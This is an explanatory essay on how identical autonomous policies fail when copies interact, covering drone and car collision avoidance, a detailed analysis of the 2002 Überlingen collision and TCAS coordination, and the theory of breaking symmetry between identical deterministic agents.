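# Failures when many copies of the same autonomous policy interact

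## What changes when every actor runs the same policy

Aircraft, drones and driverless cars increasingly meet other machines running the same software. Two airliners on converging courses usually carry collision avoidance systems of the same family, the drones in a swarm often run a single controller design, and a robotaxi operator normally installs one driving program across its fleet. Developers have mostly tested such software one machine at a time, against traffic that behaves differently. Such tests miss failures that occur only when two or more machines react to each other by the same rule.

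### Policies, copies and central control

A policy is the rule or program that maps what an actor observes to what it does. An actor here is anything that moves in an encounter, such as a drone, a car or an aircraft with its pilot. A simple example of a policy is a thermostat's rule to turn the heating on below 19 degrees. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger policy used by ACAS X, the newest family of collision avoidance systems. ACAS X stores its policy as a table that gives every available manoeuvre a numerical penalty in every situation, and the software picks the manoeuvre with the lowest penalty. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained driving policies for the streets of Tartu, Estonia. These policies are neural networks with about 600,000 adjustable numbers.

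A copy is one actor running the same policy as the others in the encounter, with its own position and its own sensor readings. Write π for the policy, o for what an actor observes and a for what it does. Two copies, A and B, then act as follows:

a_A = π(o_A) and a_B = π(o_B)

A central controller takes in both observations and returns both actions together, (a_A, a_B) = Π(o_A, o_B), so it can send one drone left and the other right even when their observations match. If the drones instead run copies of a deterministic policy, each on its own observation, they act differently only when their observations differ and the policy uses the difference.

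Central control could coordinate the actors, but it needs a fast and reliable link between them. For aircraft, Katz and colleagues describe a global scheme in which the aircraft pool all their sensor measurements and select the best joint action, and they note that it runs into trouble when the measurements are very uncertain. In practice, one aircraft leads by selecting its manoeuvre and the other follows with a compatible one, which gives up some performance but needs far less communication. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) similarly note in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that designers of software agents in general choose decentralised control for its practical and computational advantages, and then find it harder to get right.

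### Five ways in which copies fail

- Shared error: copies meet the same or a similar situation and make the same mistake. A misprint in a cookbook that doubles the salt spoils the dish in every kitchen that uses the book.
- Tie: copies choose the same action where safety needs them to choose different ones. Two people meet in a narrow corridor and both step to the same side.
- Departure: one actor stops following the policy that the others' safety relies on. Two people carry a wardrobe downstairs and one of them lets go to answer the phone. The 2002 collision over Überlingen, in which one crew followed a controller against the advice of TCAS, the cockpit collision avoidance system, belongs here.
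- Shared dependency: all copies need the same signal, service or resource, and they lose it or overload it together. When a card payment network goes down, every shop in the street stops taking cards at the same moment.
- Amplification: a disturbance grows as each copy reacts to the one before it. A driver in dense motorway traffic touches the brake, the driver behind brakes a little harder, and a kilometre back the cars stand still.

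A shared error would be an error even if only one copy were present. Hammond and colleagues worry about shared errors in AI systems generally, because a few underlying models may come to power a very large number of agents, which would then share the same weaknesses. In a tie, by contrast, each action may be sensible on its own. Stepping left in the corridor is a good move as long as the other person does not mirror it. An engineer who inspects one machine at a time can therefore catch a shared error, at least in principle, but will probably miss a tie.

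Departure is relevant here even though the actor that departs no longer behaves as a copy. The danger comes from the actor that carries on, because its policy still depends on a partner that has gone.

Some of these causes produce correlated failure, a statistical pattern in which several actors fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Shared errors and shared dependencies produce it most directly.

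### Two drones head-on

Drone A flies east and drone B flies west on the same line, 200 metres apart, each at 10 metres per second. If neither turns, they collide after 10 seconds. Both run the same policy, and both detect another drone dead ahead, closing at 20 metres per second.

If the policy is "turn 30 degrees to your own right", A turns toward the south and B toward the north, and they pass each other roughly 115 metres apart after about 11.5 seconds.

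Now suppose the policy is "turn 30 degrees towards north". A turns left and B turns right, and both drift north at 5 metres per second. They collide after the same 11.5 seconds, 58 metres north of the original spot, because adding the same sideways motion to both drones doesn't change the distance between them.

In each case both drones follow the same deterministic rule, but the two rules use different frames of reference. "Right" is relative to the drone, and the drones face opposite ways, so the same instruction moves them in opposite directions over the ground. "North" is the same direction for both drones, whichever way they face.

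The example carries over to real aircraft, but no single frame of reference is right for every encounter. Up is the same direction for both aircraft whichever way they face, so it doesn't help if both climb. Katz and colleagues therefore say that the two vertical manoeuvres should always be opposite, while two aircraft meeting head-on should turn the same way, for instance both right. In an overtaking encounter the turns should be opposite again. Both aircraft then face the same way, so if both turn right, the front aircraft's turn undoes some of the separation that the other's turn creates. For crossing paths, they write, the best choice is less clear.

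Stating the rule in the drone's own frame doesn't help either if the action is to wait. "If something is close ahead, stop and let it pass" makes both drones stop, and they hover there until a battery runs low. *STCLocker* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the same failure with cars at a junction. One car is going straight on and the other is turning left across its path; each stops for the other, and neither moves again. The two cars are in different situations, so a deadlock does not require perfect symmetry. The paper's search method, which steers several cars run by one driving system towards the same patch of road at the same time, found 188.2 such deadlocks in simulation, against 58.8 for the best competing method. These counts compare search methods and don't measure how often cars would deadlock in ordinary traffic.

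The classic standoff still occurs when the actors' situations are nearly symmetric, and a small difference between them is often enough to avoid it. *LIVEPOINT* (2025), a control method for groups of robots, measures how symmetric an approach is and slightly changes a robot's speed when a standoff is likely. Air traffic rules create a difference well in advance by having eastbound aircraft fly at odd altitudes and westbound aircraft at even ones. All aircraft follow the same rule, but it separates them because it depends on their direction.

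### Simulation, disturbances and outside adversaries

Most of the evidence on these failures comes from simulation, because looking for them with real aircraft would be dangerous. A simulation program tracks each actor's position and speed and advances the scene in small steps, often a tenth of a second. At each step, it computes what each actor would observe, runs that actor's policy to get an action, and moves the actors accordingly. To simulate copies, the tester runs the same policy for every actor, using that actor's own observation.

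A disturbance is anything in the simulation that the tester leaves to chance. In *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) give examples such as a random push on a cart that is balancing a pole, a pedestrian's steps at a crossing, and noise in a car's sensors. For aircraft encounters, which involve elaborate models of sensors and pilots, they control the random number generators, whose output determines the disturbances. The tester can draw disturbances at random many times and count the failures, or use adaptive stress testing, in which a program chooses disturbances to cause a failure by the most likely route.

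An outside adversary is an actor that does not run the tested policy and is trained or scripted to make that policy fail. *Test Automation for Interactive Scenarios via Promptable Traffic Simulation* (2025) describes the usual form in driving research, where testers deliberately alter the behaviour of surrounding vehicles to attack the software under test. This method is good at finding cut-ins that a car cannot handle, but it is a poor way to look for failures among copies. The adversary might happen to make a move that a copy would make, but nothing would distinguish it from the many moves that no copy would make.

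A search for failures among identical actors keeps the same policy fixed for all of them and varies only the disturbances. Any failure it finds is one the fleet could cause by itself, given some bad luck. The search space grows quickly with the number of actors. If each of ten cars has five possible movements, there are nearly ten million combinations at a single moment.

### Passing against others and failing against itself

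Every collision avoidance policy assumes something about what the other party will do. The simplest assumption is that it will keep its current velocity. A robot with such a policy works out which of its own velocities would lead to a collision and picks one that would not. This works when the other robot does hold its course, but when the other robot runs the same policy, both may swerve at once, as *Multi-Agent Obstacle Avoidance using Velocity Obstacles and Control Barrier Functions* (2024) explains. Each then finds that, given the other's new velocity, no collision is due, so both turn back, and then they swerve again. *NH-TTC* (2019) reproduces this pattern with two simulated agents trying to swap places, and they do get past each other, but jerkily. The outcome could be worse with less room or slower reactions.

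*Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) shows a self-driving car that avoids a pre-programmed vehicle. When the second vehicle runs the same kind of driving software instead, with the same start and end positions, the two collide. This example shows that such failures can happen and that the test with only one self-driving car missed this one, but it doesn't show how common they are.

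The reverse happens when a policy assumes that others will cooperate. Roboticists stopped the swerving by having each robot do half of the avoiding, which works as long as both do their share. Sisask and colleagues trained their driving policies by self-play, with one policy controlling every moving car in the simulation. In 63 test scenes that put two copies on a collision course at a junction or roundabout, none collided. In other simulated traffic, the policy sometimes pulled out to pass a vehicle while another was coming towards it. Both cars braked in time, but then neither did anything to clear the blockage. The researchers list relying too much on others to cooperate among the policy's faults.

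More training against copies does not seem to remove the problem. *CounterPlay* (2026) reports that failures to yield and long hesitations persisted after 100 billion steps of self-play, and that simply training longer brought limited gains.

A policy that no longer drives among copies of itself may do worse because its partners differ from it or because they don't react to it. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) partly separates these two effects. Its policies did about as well with independently trained versions of the same policy as with themselves, but they succeeded less often when the surrounding cars replayed recorded human journeys, which cannot react. For these policies, having partners that react seems to matter more than having exact copies as partners. The paper attributes the versions' compatibility to their shared human-like starting point,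 so the finding may not hold for policies trained from scratch. Replayed cars are also a harsh test, since a real driver would usually brake.

Running the same policy matters most when actors need a shared convention. Driving on the left or on the right works equally well, as long as everyone chooses the same side. Hammond and colleagues tested this with language models that chose driving actions from descriptions of a scene. They trained one model to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and another to pull over to the left, as in India. Together, the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The experiment is small and artificial, but it is hard to dispute that mismatched conventions can cause this kind of failure.

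The effects of departing from the shared policy can be milder than this suggests. *3-D Reciprocal Collision Avoidance on Physical Quadrotor Helicopters with On-Board Sensing* (2014) considers a case where one robot makes its half of the avoidance maneuver and the other flies straight on. Half of the necessary change remains after one cycle, a quarter after two, and so on. This is enough to avoid a collision in most practical cases if the cycles are short and each robot treats the other as slightly larger than it is. Whether a departure causes an accident depends on whether the remaining copy keeps correcting and how much time it has.

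### What each kind of evidence can show

An accident investigation can establish that a failure happened and trace the events that led to it in great detail, but it covers only one case, so it cannot give a failure rate. Theory can show what must or cannot happen under stated assumptions, as with the drones that turn north, though real machines may not meet those assumptions.

Random simulation can estimate failure rates if the model of traffic behavior is sound and failures are frequent enough to count. Katz and colleagues point out that measuring a one-in-a-billion event takes billions of simulated encounters. A directed search finds rare failures with far less computation and can indicate which is most likely. But it needs accurate models of every actor, as Koren and colleagues stress, and it may converge on a failure that is not the most likely. Finding no failures does not guarantee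 that none exist.

Self-play in simulation can test a policy with its copies over more driving than any road test, but a good score may depend on the other vehicles being copies. Experiments with real vehicles include the delays and sensor errors that simulations simplify, but they can cover only a few arrangements, all of which must be safe to run. The two main developmental flight tests of the airliner version of ACAS X together included only 279 scripted encounters.

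Incidents in deployed systems are the most realistic evidence and the hardest to interpret. If forty robotaxis stop on the same evening, the cause may be their shared software, the phone network they all use, or a flood that also stopped human drivers. To tell these causes apart, investigators need the operator's logs and a record of what happened to other vehicles on the same streets.

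## The Überlingen collision and how two TCAS units coordinate

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154M with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots collided at 34,890 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. All 71 people died. Both aircraft carried the same make of collision avoidance computer, running version 7 of TCAS II. Thirty-six seconds before the collision, the two computers advised the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. An air traffic controller had just told the Tupolev's crew to descend, and they followed the controller.

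Germany's Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Investigation (BFU) reconstructed the sequence from flight recorders, radio and radar recordings, and a memory chip that survived in the Tupolev's wreckage. Its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) shows which part of the scheme failed and which parts worked.

### How TCAS arrives at an advisory

TCAS needs no equipment on the ground. It sends out radio interrogations, and the transponders of nearby aircraft automatically reply with their altitude. The delay before a reply gives the distance, and a directional antenna gives the bearing. It covers up to 40 nautical miles ahead and about 9,000 feet above and below.

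The computer uses successive replies to estimate how soon the two aircraft will be closest to each other. Above 20,000 feet, it issues a traffic advisory when that time falls below 48 seconds and a resolution advisory when it falls below 35. After a traffic advisory, the crew should look for the other aircraft and get ready, but should not manoeuvre. *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a study of the accident by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, gives two reasons for this: the cockpit display is too imprecise to steer by, and nothing at that stage coordinates the manoeuvre with the other aircraft.

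Before it issues a resolution advisory, the computer chooses a direction. It projects two paths for its own aircraft, one climbing and one descending. Both assume that the pilot takes five seconds to react and then changes the vertical speed, at about a quarter of g, to 1,500 feet per minute. Write v for that speed (25 feet per second), a for the acceleration (about 8 feet per second squared) and T for the seconds from the advisory to the closest point. The aircraft then moves up or down by

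d = v(T − 5) − v²/2a

In the 36 seconds available at Überlingen, the modeled climb or descent would change an aircraft's altitude by about 740 feet. The computer compares the separation that each path would produce and, where possible, avoids a path that crosses the other aircraft's altitude. If both aircraft are in level flight, the higher one therefore normally climbs.

After choosing a direction, the computer picks the weakest advisory that still leaves enough vertical distance between the aircraft. If they already have some vertical distance between them, the advisory may be an instruction not to climb, or not to climb faster than 500 feet per minute, and the crew may hardly have to change anything. If both aircraft are level at the same altitude, one needs a full climb and the other a full descent.

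The computer repeats the calculation every second. It can weaken the advisory, strengthen it to 2,500 feet per minute, or, in version 7, reverse it. A voice announces the advisory, and a dial shows the required vertical speeds in green and the forbidden ones in red. The pilot has to switch off the autopilot and fly the manoeuvre by hand.

### Coordination messages and the lower-address rule

If each computer chose a direction alone, both could choose "climb". To prevent this, the first computer to identify the other aircraft as a threat chooses a direction and sends a coordination message over the transponder link that rules out that direction for the other aircraft. If the first has chosen to climb, the second must choose among the descending advisories.

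The remaining case is when both computers decide at the same moment, before either has received a message. They may then choose the same direction. TCAS breaks the tie with the Mode S address, an identification number unique to each aircraft's transponder. The aircraft with the lower address keeps its choice and the one with the higher address reverses. This works even when two copies are in perfectly symmetric situations, because the addresses don't depend on the encounter and always differ.

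The two resolution advisories at Überlingen came simultaneously, so this rule could have mattered. The BFU published both addresses, and the Tupolev's was lower. But the computers did not have to use the rule, because they tracked the Tupolev as one or two 25-foot steps higher than the Boeing, although both aircraft were flying at a nominal 36,000 feet. According to the BFU, this difference is why the Tupolev was told to climb and the Boeing to descend.

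The two TCAS units coordinate which aircraft climbs and which descends, but not the later advisories to climb or descend faster. Each unit issues those from its own calculation, and at Überlingen they came 14 seconds apart.

### The last fifty seconds

The Boeing reached 36,000 feet at 21:29:50 UTC, shortly before midnight local time. The Tupolev, already at that altitude, called the control centre in Zurich 21 seconds later. Zurich handled this part of German airspace under an agreement between Germany and Switzerland. The aircraft were about 64 nautical miles apart on paths that crossed at right angles, and the controller did not notice the conflict. He needed to tell the Tupolev to descend by 21:33:49 to keep the prescribed separation, but he did so a minute after that.

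The table follows the BFU's clock.

| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing | Zurich controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | Traffic advisory | Traffic advisory; the copilot is away from his seat | |
| 21:34:49 | | | Starts telling the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet |
| 21:34:56 | Advisory to climb; the pilot pushes the nose down | Advisory to descend | Finishes his instruction |
| 21:34:58 | | The captain switches off the autopilot and starts down | |
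| 21:35:02 | The pilot pulls back; the descent stops steepening | | |
| 21:35:03 | | | Repeats the instruction |
| 21:35:05 | The pilot pushes again; the descent soon exceeds 2,000 feet per minute | | |
| 21:35:10 | | Advisory to descend faster | |
| 21:35:13 | | | Reports traffic on the right; it is on the left |
| 21:35:19 | | The crew report a "TCAS descent" | Does not hear the report |
| 21:35:24 | Advisory to climb faster | | |
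| 21:35:32 | Collision | Collision | |

The controller began telling the Tupolev's crew to descend shortly before the resolution advisory told them to climb. His instruction took nearly eight seconds to say, and the instructor in the right-hand seat, who was in command, ordered the descent before it was over. The end of the instruction, the first movement of the controls and the advisory all came within about a second.

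A copilot sitting behind the two pilots, with no duties on this flight, pointed out that the TCAS advisory was to climb. The instructor answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated his instruction to descend, which ended the discussion. The BFU concluded that only this copilot had apparently judged the advisory correctly. When the advisory to climb faster sounded eight seconds before the collision, he was again the only one to comment on it.

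The Boeing's captain was briefly alone at the controls because the copilot had gone to the lavatory. Both crews were on the same frequency, so he could in principle have heard the controller tell the Tupolev to descend, but his own advisory sounded during the last second of that message. The investigators judged that he reacted correctly. He began to descend within the five seconds that TCAS allows, and 12 seconds after switching off the autopilot he had reached a descent rate of 1,500 feet per minute.

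The controller's radar picture refreshed every 12 seconds, and at 21:35:12 it still showed the Boeing within tolerance of its old altitude. No active link sent resolution advisories to the ground automatically, so he depended on the crew's radio call to learn of the Boeing's. That call came while another aircraft was calling him on a second frequency. By then he had seen the Tupolev start to descend, considered the problem solved and moved to a different workstation.

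Looking out of the window didn't help either crew. The Tupolev's commander said almost a minute before the collision that he could see the other aircraft, but it was dark and the two were closing at about 365 metres per second. The BFU calculated that the Boeing looked about as large as a 2-millimetre object held a metre away when the advisory sounded, and about as large as a 10-millimetre object eight seconds before the collision. At night and at that height, a pilot cannot reliably tell whether a distant light is slightly above or slightly below.

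### What the investigators blamed

The BFU named two immediate causes. Air traffic control noticed the conflict too late and told the Tupolev to descend when the prescribed separation could no longer be ensured. The Tupolev's crew followed this instruction, and kept following it against the TCAS advisory to climb. The BFU also named three systemic causes. International and national rules had not properly integrated TCAS into the rest of aviation, and were incomplete and partly contradictory. The management of the Swiss air traffic control company did not make sure that controllers continuously staffed every open workstation at night. It had also for years tolerated one of the two night controllers going off to rest when traffic was light.

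The controller's working conditions explain much of the first cause. His colleague had left at about 21:15. Technicians were reorganising the control system that night, and the work had disabled the visual alert that would have marked the conflict on his screen. The BFU estimated that the alert would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision. The work had also cut the direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres. Controllers in Karlsruhe got an alert and rang Zurich eleven times without getting through.

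At the same time, a delayed Airbus was approaching Friedrichshafen. The controller had to handle it from a second workstation on a different frequency, and he needed the backup telephone to announce the flight, but that telephone was faulty. He also did not know that two people who could have helped with the technical work were in the room. The BFU saw no reason to doubt his general competence.

In his *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report* (2004), Johnson, an outside reviewer for the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol, thought the investigators should have said more about the risk assessment that ought to come before such maintenance. He also found that the Swiss organisations had missed chances to learn from two earlier near misses that were similar in some ways to the events before the collision. Skyguide, the air traffic control company, accepted the criticism of its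 training and safety management, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

The rules matter more for the behaviour of the two crews. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets international flying rules, had published procedures that let pilots use their "best judgement and full authority" to resolve a conflict. The procedures did not cover a controller and TCAS giving opposite directions at the same time. There was a warning against manoeuvring opposite to an advisory, but it was in an annex that consisted mainly of technical specifications.

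The manufacturer's guide for pilots called TCAS a backup to air traffic control, which pilots could take to mean that the controller has priority. A leaflet from the Joint Aviation Authorities, an association of European regulators, clearly advised pilots who received conflicting instructions to follow the resolution advisory. But neither Russia nor Bahrain, where the two operators were based, was a member.

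The Tupolev's manual gave conflicting guidance. It described correctly carrying out air traffic control instructions as the most important means of avoiding a collision, and its table of responses listed the climb as a recommendation. Another passage prohibited any manoeuvre contrary to a TCAS advisory. The FAA's conclusion that both crews were following the procedures on which they had trained is a little too generous, because the Tupolev's crew followed one part of their manual and broke another.

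The crew's limited training with TCAS made the choice harder. Russia did not require TCAS on domestic flights, and the airline had no TCAS-equipped simulator. The two pilots at the controls had made 16 flights abroad with TCAS between them that year, and neither had received a real advisory in conditions like these.

### Two schemes that would each have worked

If both crews had obeyed TCAS after the five-second delay it assumes, each aircraft would have moved about 740 feet by the formula above, and they would have passed roughly 1,500 feet apart. The Boeing's crew actually took a little longer to build up their descent, which would have reduced the separation by perhaps 50 feet.

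The BFU states that the controller's instruction, though late, would also have averted the collision if TCAS had not reacted. The altitudes support this, because the Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by the time of the collision, and a Boeing that had stayed level would have been that far above it.

Even if the Tupolev crew had ignored both TCAS and the controller and held their altitude, they would probably have been safe. The Boeing, descending at a steady 1,500 feet per minute, would have passed some 700 feet below them. The aircraft collided because one followed TCAS and the other followed the controller. Each scheme is safe if everyone follows it, as with the opposite conventions for emergency vehicles that the two language models were trained on.

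The failure at Überlingen occurred when the crew of one aircraft departed from its computer's advisory. The two computers were copies in a fairly strict sense, with the same software version from the same manufacturer, but they didn't make a shared error or tie. Each advisory was right given the other, and the two directions were opposite.

If the policy includes the crew's rule for reacting to an advisory, the two aircraft were not running the same policy. A tester who connected the two TCAS computers and had simulated pilots obey every advisory would have found nothing wrong. To find this failure, the tester has to run the same collision avoidance software on both aircraft and vary the pilots' responses, including maneuvers opposite to the advisory.

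The accident also shows that a partner that moves the wrong way can be much worse than one that does nothing. The robots in the previous section could usually cope with a partner that flew straight on, but at Überlingen the remaining copy's correction made things worse.

The BFU's coarse data allow only a rough estimate of how much worse. At 21:35:10 the Tupolev was descending at about 1,870 feet per minute and the Boeing at about 1,460, so the Tupolev was getting farther below the Boeing. Then the Boeing's computer issued an advisory to descend faster, and the crew complied, descending at about 2,600 feet per minute. The investigators note that this reduced the altitude difference. If the Boeing had kept to 1,500 feet per minute and the Tupolev had flown as it did, the Boeing would have been roughly 400 feet above the Tupolev when their paths crossed. The Boeing's captain had no way of knowing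 this and did exactly what the scheme required.

### Why the advisories did not reverse

Version 7 could already reverse an advisory. The function was meant for encounters in which the aircraft had swapped vertical positions, which is likely when one crew flies against its advisory. At Überlingen a reversal would have changed the Boeing's advisory to a climb and the Tupolev's to a descent, which its crew were already flying.

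The BFU lists four conditions for a reversal:

1. The predicted separation at the closest point must be greater in the new direction than in the old one, and greater than 100 feet.
2. The aircraft must already be more than 100 feet apart in the new direction.
3. At least nine seconds must have passed since the first advisory.
4. At least four seconds must remain before the predicted collision.

The timing conditions allowed a reversal for more than 20 seconds. The investigators say only that the conditions for a reversal were not met, but their altitude data suggest that the unmet condition was the 100-foot requirement. The Tupolev started slightly above the Boeing, and within about eight seconds of the advisories it had descended to the same altitude or just below. The two aircraft then descended almost together, and they were still less than 100 feet apart in altitude when the Tupolev's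 advisory to climb faster sounded at 21:35:24. The data don't give the exact gap because the altitudes were stored in steps of 128 feet and the samples are mostly two seconds apart.

The designers set these conditions because TCAS might otherwise reverse its advisories often, and crews who heard "climb" and then "descend" a few seconds later might stop trusting it. A reversal is also dangerous if it comes just as a slow crew begins to obey the original advisory.

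The Tupolev shows how hard this is to judge. Six seconds after the advisory to climb, its pilot pulled back on the control column. The investigators thought he was adjusting the descent, but they acknowledged that it could have been a delayed response to the advisory. They had both flight recorders and months to study them and still could not be sure, so a computer that receives only altitudes will sometimes misjudge a pilot's response.

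Version 7.1 of TCAS II, published in 2008, changed the reversal logic to deal with this kind of encounter. It checks whether the aircraft are moving as their advisories require. If two equipped aircraft keep converging while both climb or both descend because one crew is not complying, version 7.1 can reverse the complying aircraft's advisory, even when the two are less than 100 feet apart. The other aircraft's advisory then reverses too. European rules have required version 7.1 on airliners since December 2015.

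The earlier logic relied heavily on the other aircraft continuing to act as a copy of the same policy. The later logic tests that assumption during the encounter and stops relying on it when the evidence against it is strong enough. It still needs a few seconds of movement in the wrong direction to detect that the other aircraft has departed from the policy, and then a crew that reacts quickly to a reversed advisory.

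### The Japanese near miss and the change of rules

Much the same thing had happened seventeen months earlier, on 31 January 2001, when two Japan Airlines aircraft, a Boeing 747 and a DC-10, were converging south of the Japanese coast. A trainee controller meant to tell the DC-10 to descend but gave the 747's flight number by mistake, so the 747 began to descend. TCAS then advised the 747's crew to climb and the DC-10's crew to descend. The 747's captain kept following the controller's instruction and the DC-10's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended.

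The two crews saw each other in time. The 747's captain dived under the DC-10, and the aircraft missed each other by little more than 100 metres. About 100 people in the 747 were injured. As at Überlingen, the computers chose compatible directions and one crew followed the controller instead. One clear difference is that the Japanese crews met in daylight, when a pilot can judge another aircraft's path early enough to avoid it.

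The second case makes it difficult to treat Überlingen as one crew's odd decision. In both cockpits, the pilots had an instruction from a controller who was responsible for separating the aircraft and seemed to see the whole picture. The Tupolev's crew heard from the controller first and had already begun to act on the instruction when the TCAS advisory came. An advisory that contradicts an action in progress is harder to follow than one that arrives in level flight.

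In October 2002, before publishing its final report, the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow TCAS advisories even when a controller says otherwise. ICAO rewrote its procedures in late 2003. Pilots must now follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and they must not manoeuvre in the opposite direction.

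The new rule leaves the software unchanged but removes the choice between two schemes, which makes the crews' rule for reacting as uniform as the computers. Johnson tabulates later recommendations that also sought uniformity, through simulator training on advisories, consistent responses among all users, a revised manufacturer's guide, and a link that would show advisories to controllers. With such a link, the Zurich controller could have learned of the Boeing's descent without hearing the crew's call.

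Despite the rule, some crews respond to advisories late, too gently or in the wrong direction. Simulations of TCAS and its successor, ACAS X, therefore have to treat the pilot's response as uncertain.

### What one accident can establish

The physical evidence from Überlingen is unusually good. Fire and impact destroyed the Boeing's TCAS computer, but each computer stores data from the other aircraft, so the investigators recovered much of the Boeing's record by reading the Tupolev's memory chip bit by bit. The chip didn't contain the Boeing's advisory to descend faster, and they took that from the cockpit voice recorder. There is little doubt about what the computers advised or how the aircraft moved. The crew's reasons are less certain because the evidence for them is a few words and the movements of the controls.

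This one case is enough to show that two TCAS units can work and coordinate correctly and still not prevent a collision. It also shows that the conditions for a reversal could block a reversal in an encounter that needed it.

The Überlingen collision alone cannot establish a failure rate, and neither can a larger set of accident reports. Investigators learn that a crew followed the controller instead of TCAS when the aircraft collide or nearly do, but they hear much less about crews who did the same and passed the other aircraft at a comfortable distance.

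One accident cannot show which of its conditions matters most in general. The BFU's account contains at least four points at which a small change might have prevented the collision: a visual alert on the controller's screen, a working telephone, a second controller in the room, and a crew who climbed. It does not show that these four problems are equally common or equally worth fixing.

Überlingen strongly suggests that the 100-foot condition for reversing advisories was too strict in that encounter. But a looser condition would also reverse some advisories that would have worked, and some of those reversals could do harm. Deciding where to set the threshold requires examining many encounters in which pilots comply, delay, or do the opposite.

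## What theory says about identical policies

A proof covers every encounter that meets its assumptions, including those that nobody has flown or simulated. It guarantees nothing about other encounters, so the assumptions matter as much as the conclusion.

### Why copies in a symmetric situation stay tied

Two deterministic copies that start in a symmetric situation take the same action at every later step, however long they interact and however sophisticated their program is. The two drones that both turn north are an example with a single decision.

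Give each copy a memory s as well as an observation o. At every step the program F turns these into an action a and an updated memory s′:

(a, s′) = F(s, o)

The situation is symmetric if both copies hold the same memory and observe the same thing, and if swapping them would change nothing that either can observe. Two freshly started drones that meet head-on in still air are an example. Each has another drone dead ahead, at the same distance and closing at the same speed. The proof is by induction:

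1. The situation is symmetric at step 0, by assumption.
2. Suppose it is symmetric at step t. Both copies then put the same s and o into the same F, so they take the same action and store the same new memory. Each has done the same thing from an equivalent position, so the situation is symmetric at step t + 1.
3. It is therefore symmetric at every step.

At no step does one copy climb while the other descends, or one go while the other waits.

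Two drones can remain symmetric and still pass each other safely if both turn right. But if they can only climb or descend, they will be at the same altitude at every step until they meet.

Angluin showed in 1980 that identical machines in a network, typically connected in a ring, cannot elect a leader by any deterministic program, as *The Topology of Randomized Symmetry-Breaking Distributed Computing* (2021) recounts. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) explains that as soon as one machine declares itself the leader, every machine in an equivalent position does the same. *On the Self-stabilization of Mobile Robots in Graphs* (2007) proves a similar result for identical robots that move around a ring, even if each has unlimited memory.

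The best-known example is the dining philosophers problem. Lehmann and Rabin (1981), in *On the Advantages of Free Choice*, consider philosophers at a round table with one chopstick between each pair of neighbours. A philosopher needs both adjacent chopsticks to eat. If they all follow the rule "pick up the left one, then wait for the right one" and act at the same time, each ends up holding one chopstick and they all wait forever.

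Lehmann and Rabin prove that no other deterministic rule can guarantee that someone eats if the philosophers are identical, start in the same state and have no central coordinator. In their proof, the philosophers take turns in order around the table, round after round. If the table is symmetric at the start of a round, it is symmetric again at the end. The philosophers never act at the same instant, so slightly staggered timing is not enough to break a tie.

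A large difference in timing is sometimes enough for identical machines to elect a leader. Miller (2020), in *Deterministic Leader Election in Anonymous Radio Networks*, studies identical radio nodes that differ only in when they wake up. For some patterns of waking times, he can construct a program that elects a leader, but he also proves that no single program works for every solvable pattern, even with only four nodes. A fleet that runs one program in every situation faces this harder problem.

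Real situations are never exactly symmetric, but a difference matters only if the program can detect it. When altitudes are reported in steps of 25 feet, as at Überlingen, two aircraft a few feet apart may report the same altitude, and then the software has no way to tell them apart.

This result is useful to testers because applying it takes only one simulation run. The tester starts two deterministic copies in a symmetric situation with all noise switched off. If safety requires the copies to act differently, they are certain to fail. Random sampling would almost never draw this exact situation.

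### Identity, convention and chance

To break a tie, copies need a difference that their program can use. Designers have three ways to supply one.

An identity is a label that differs between copies. In the simplest rule, given in *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems*, the copy with the smallest or largest label wins. The lower-address rule in TCAS works this way. Such a rule breaks the tie immediately and with certainty, but it needs a working link so that each copy can learn the other's label. The labels must also be unique, because two drones that left the factory with the same default number would still be tied.

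A convention is a rule built into the policy. Some conventions make the symmetric outcome safe, as when both drones turn right. Others use an existing difference, as when a car gives way to traffic from its right. Conventions need no communication, but each leaves some cases unresolved. If four cars reach a junction at once, one on each road, every driver has a car to the right and waits. Their situation is symmetric, and by the induction argument it stays symmetric.

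Chance works differently, because copies that toss coins no longer do the same thing in the same situation. Suppose two aircraft are at the same altitude and each copy picks "up" or "down" with equal probability. The four outcomes are up-up, down-down, up-down and down-up, all equally likely, and the first two leave the copies tied. They then toss again. If the tosses are independent,

P(still tied after k rounds) = (1/2)^k = 2^(−k)

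The copies need two rounds on average to break the tie, but they can take longer, which matters when time is short. Suppose each copy learns the other's choice only by watching it move. A crew takes about five seconds to respond, and the aircraft needs a few more to change its altitude noticeably. A 35-second warning then leaves time for roughly three rounds, after which the copies are still tied one time in eight.

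If the copies can exchange their choices by radio before anyone moves, they can quickly run many rounds, and after 30 rounds the probability that they are still tied is about one in a billion. But copies that can exchange choices can usually exchange labels too, which break the tie in one round.

The coin also has to be fair. If each copy picks "up" with probability p, they tie in a given round with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is smallest at p = 1/2. If training leaves both copies choosing "up" 90% of the time, they tie in 82% of rounds and are still tied after three rounds 55% of the time. The tosses must also be independent. Software produces random numbers from a starting value called a seed, so two copies with the same seed toss the same sequence. They are then deterministic copies with the same memory, and the induction argument applies in full.

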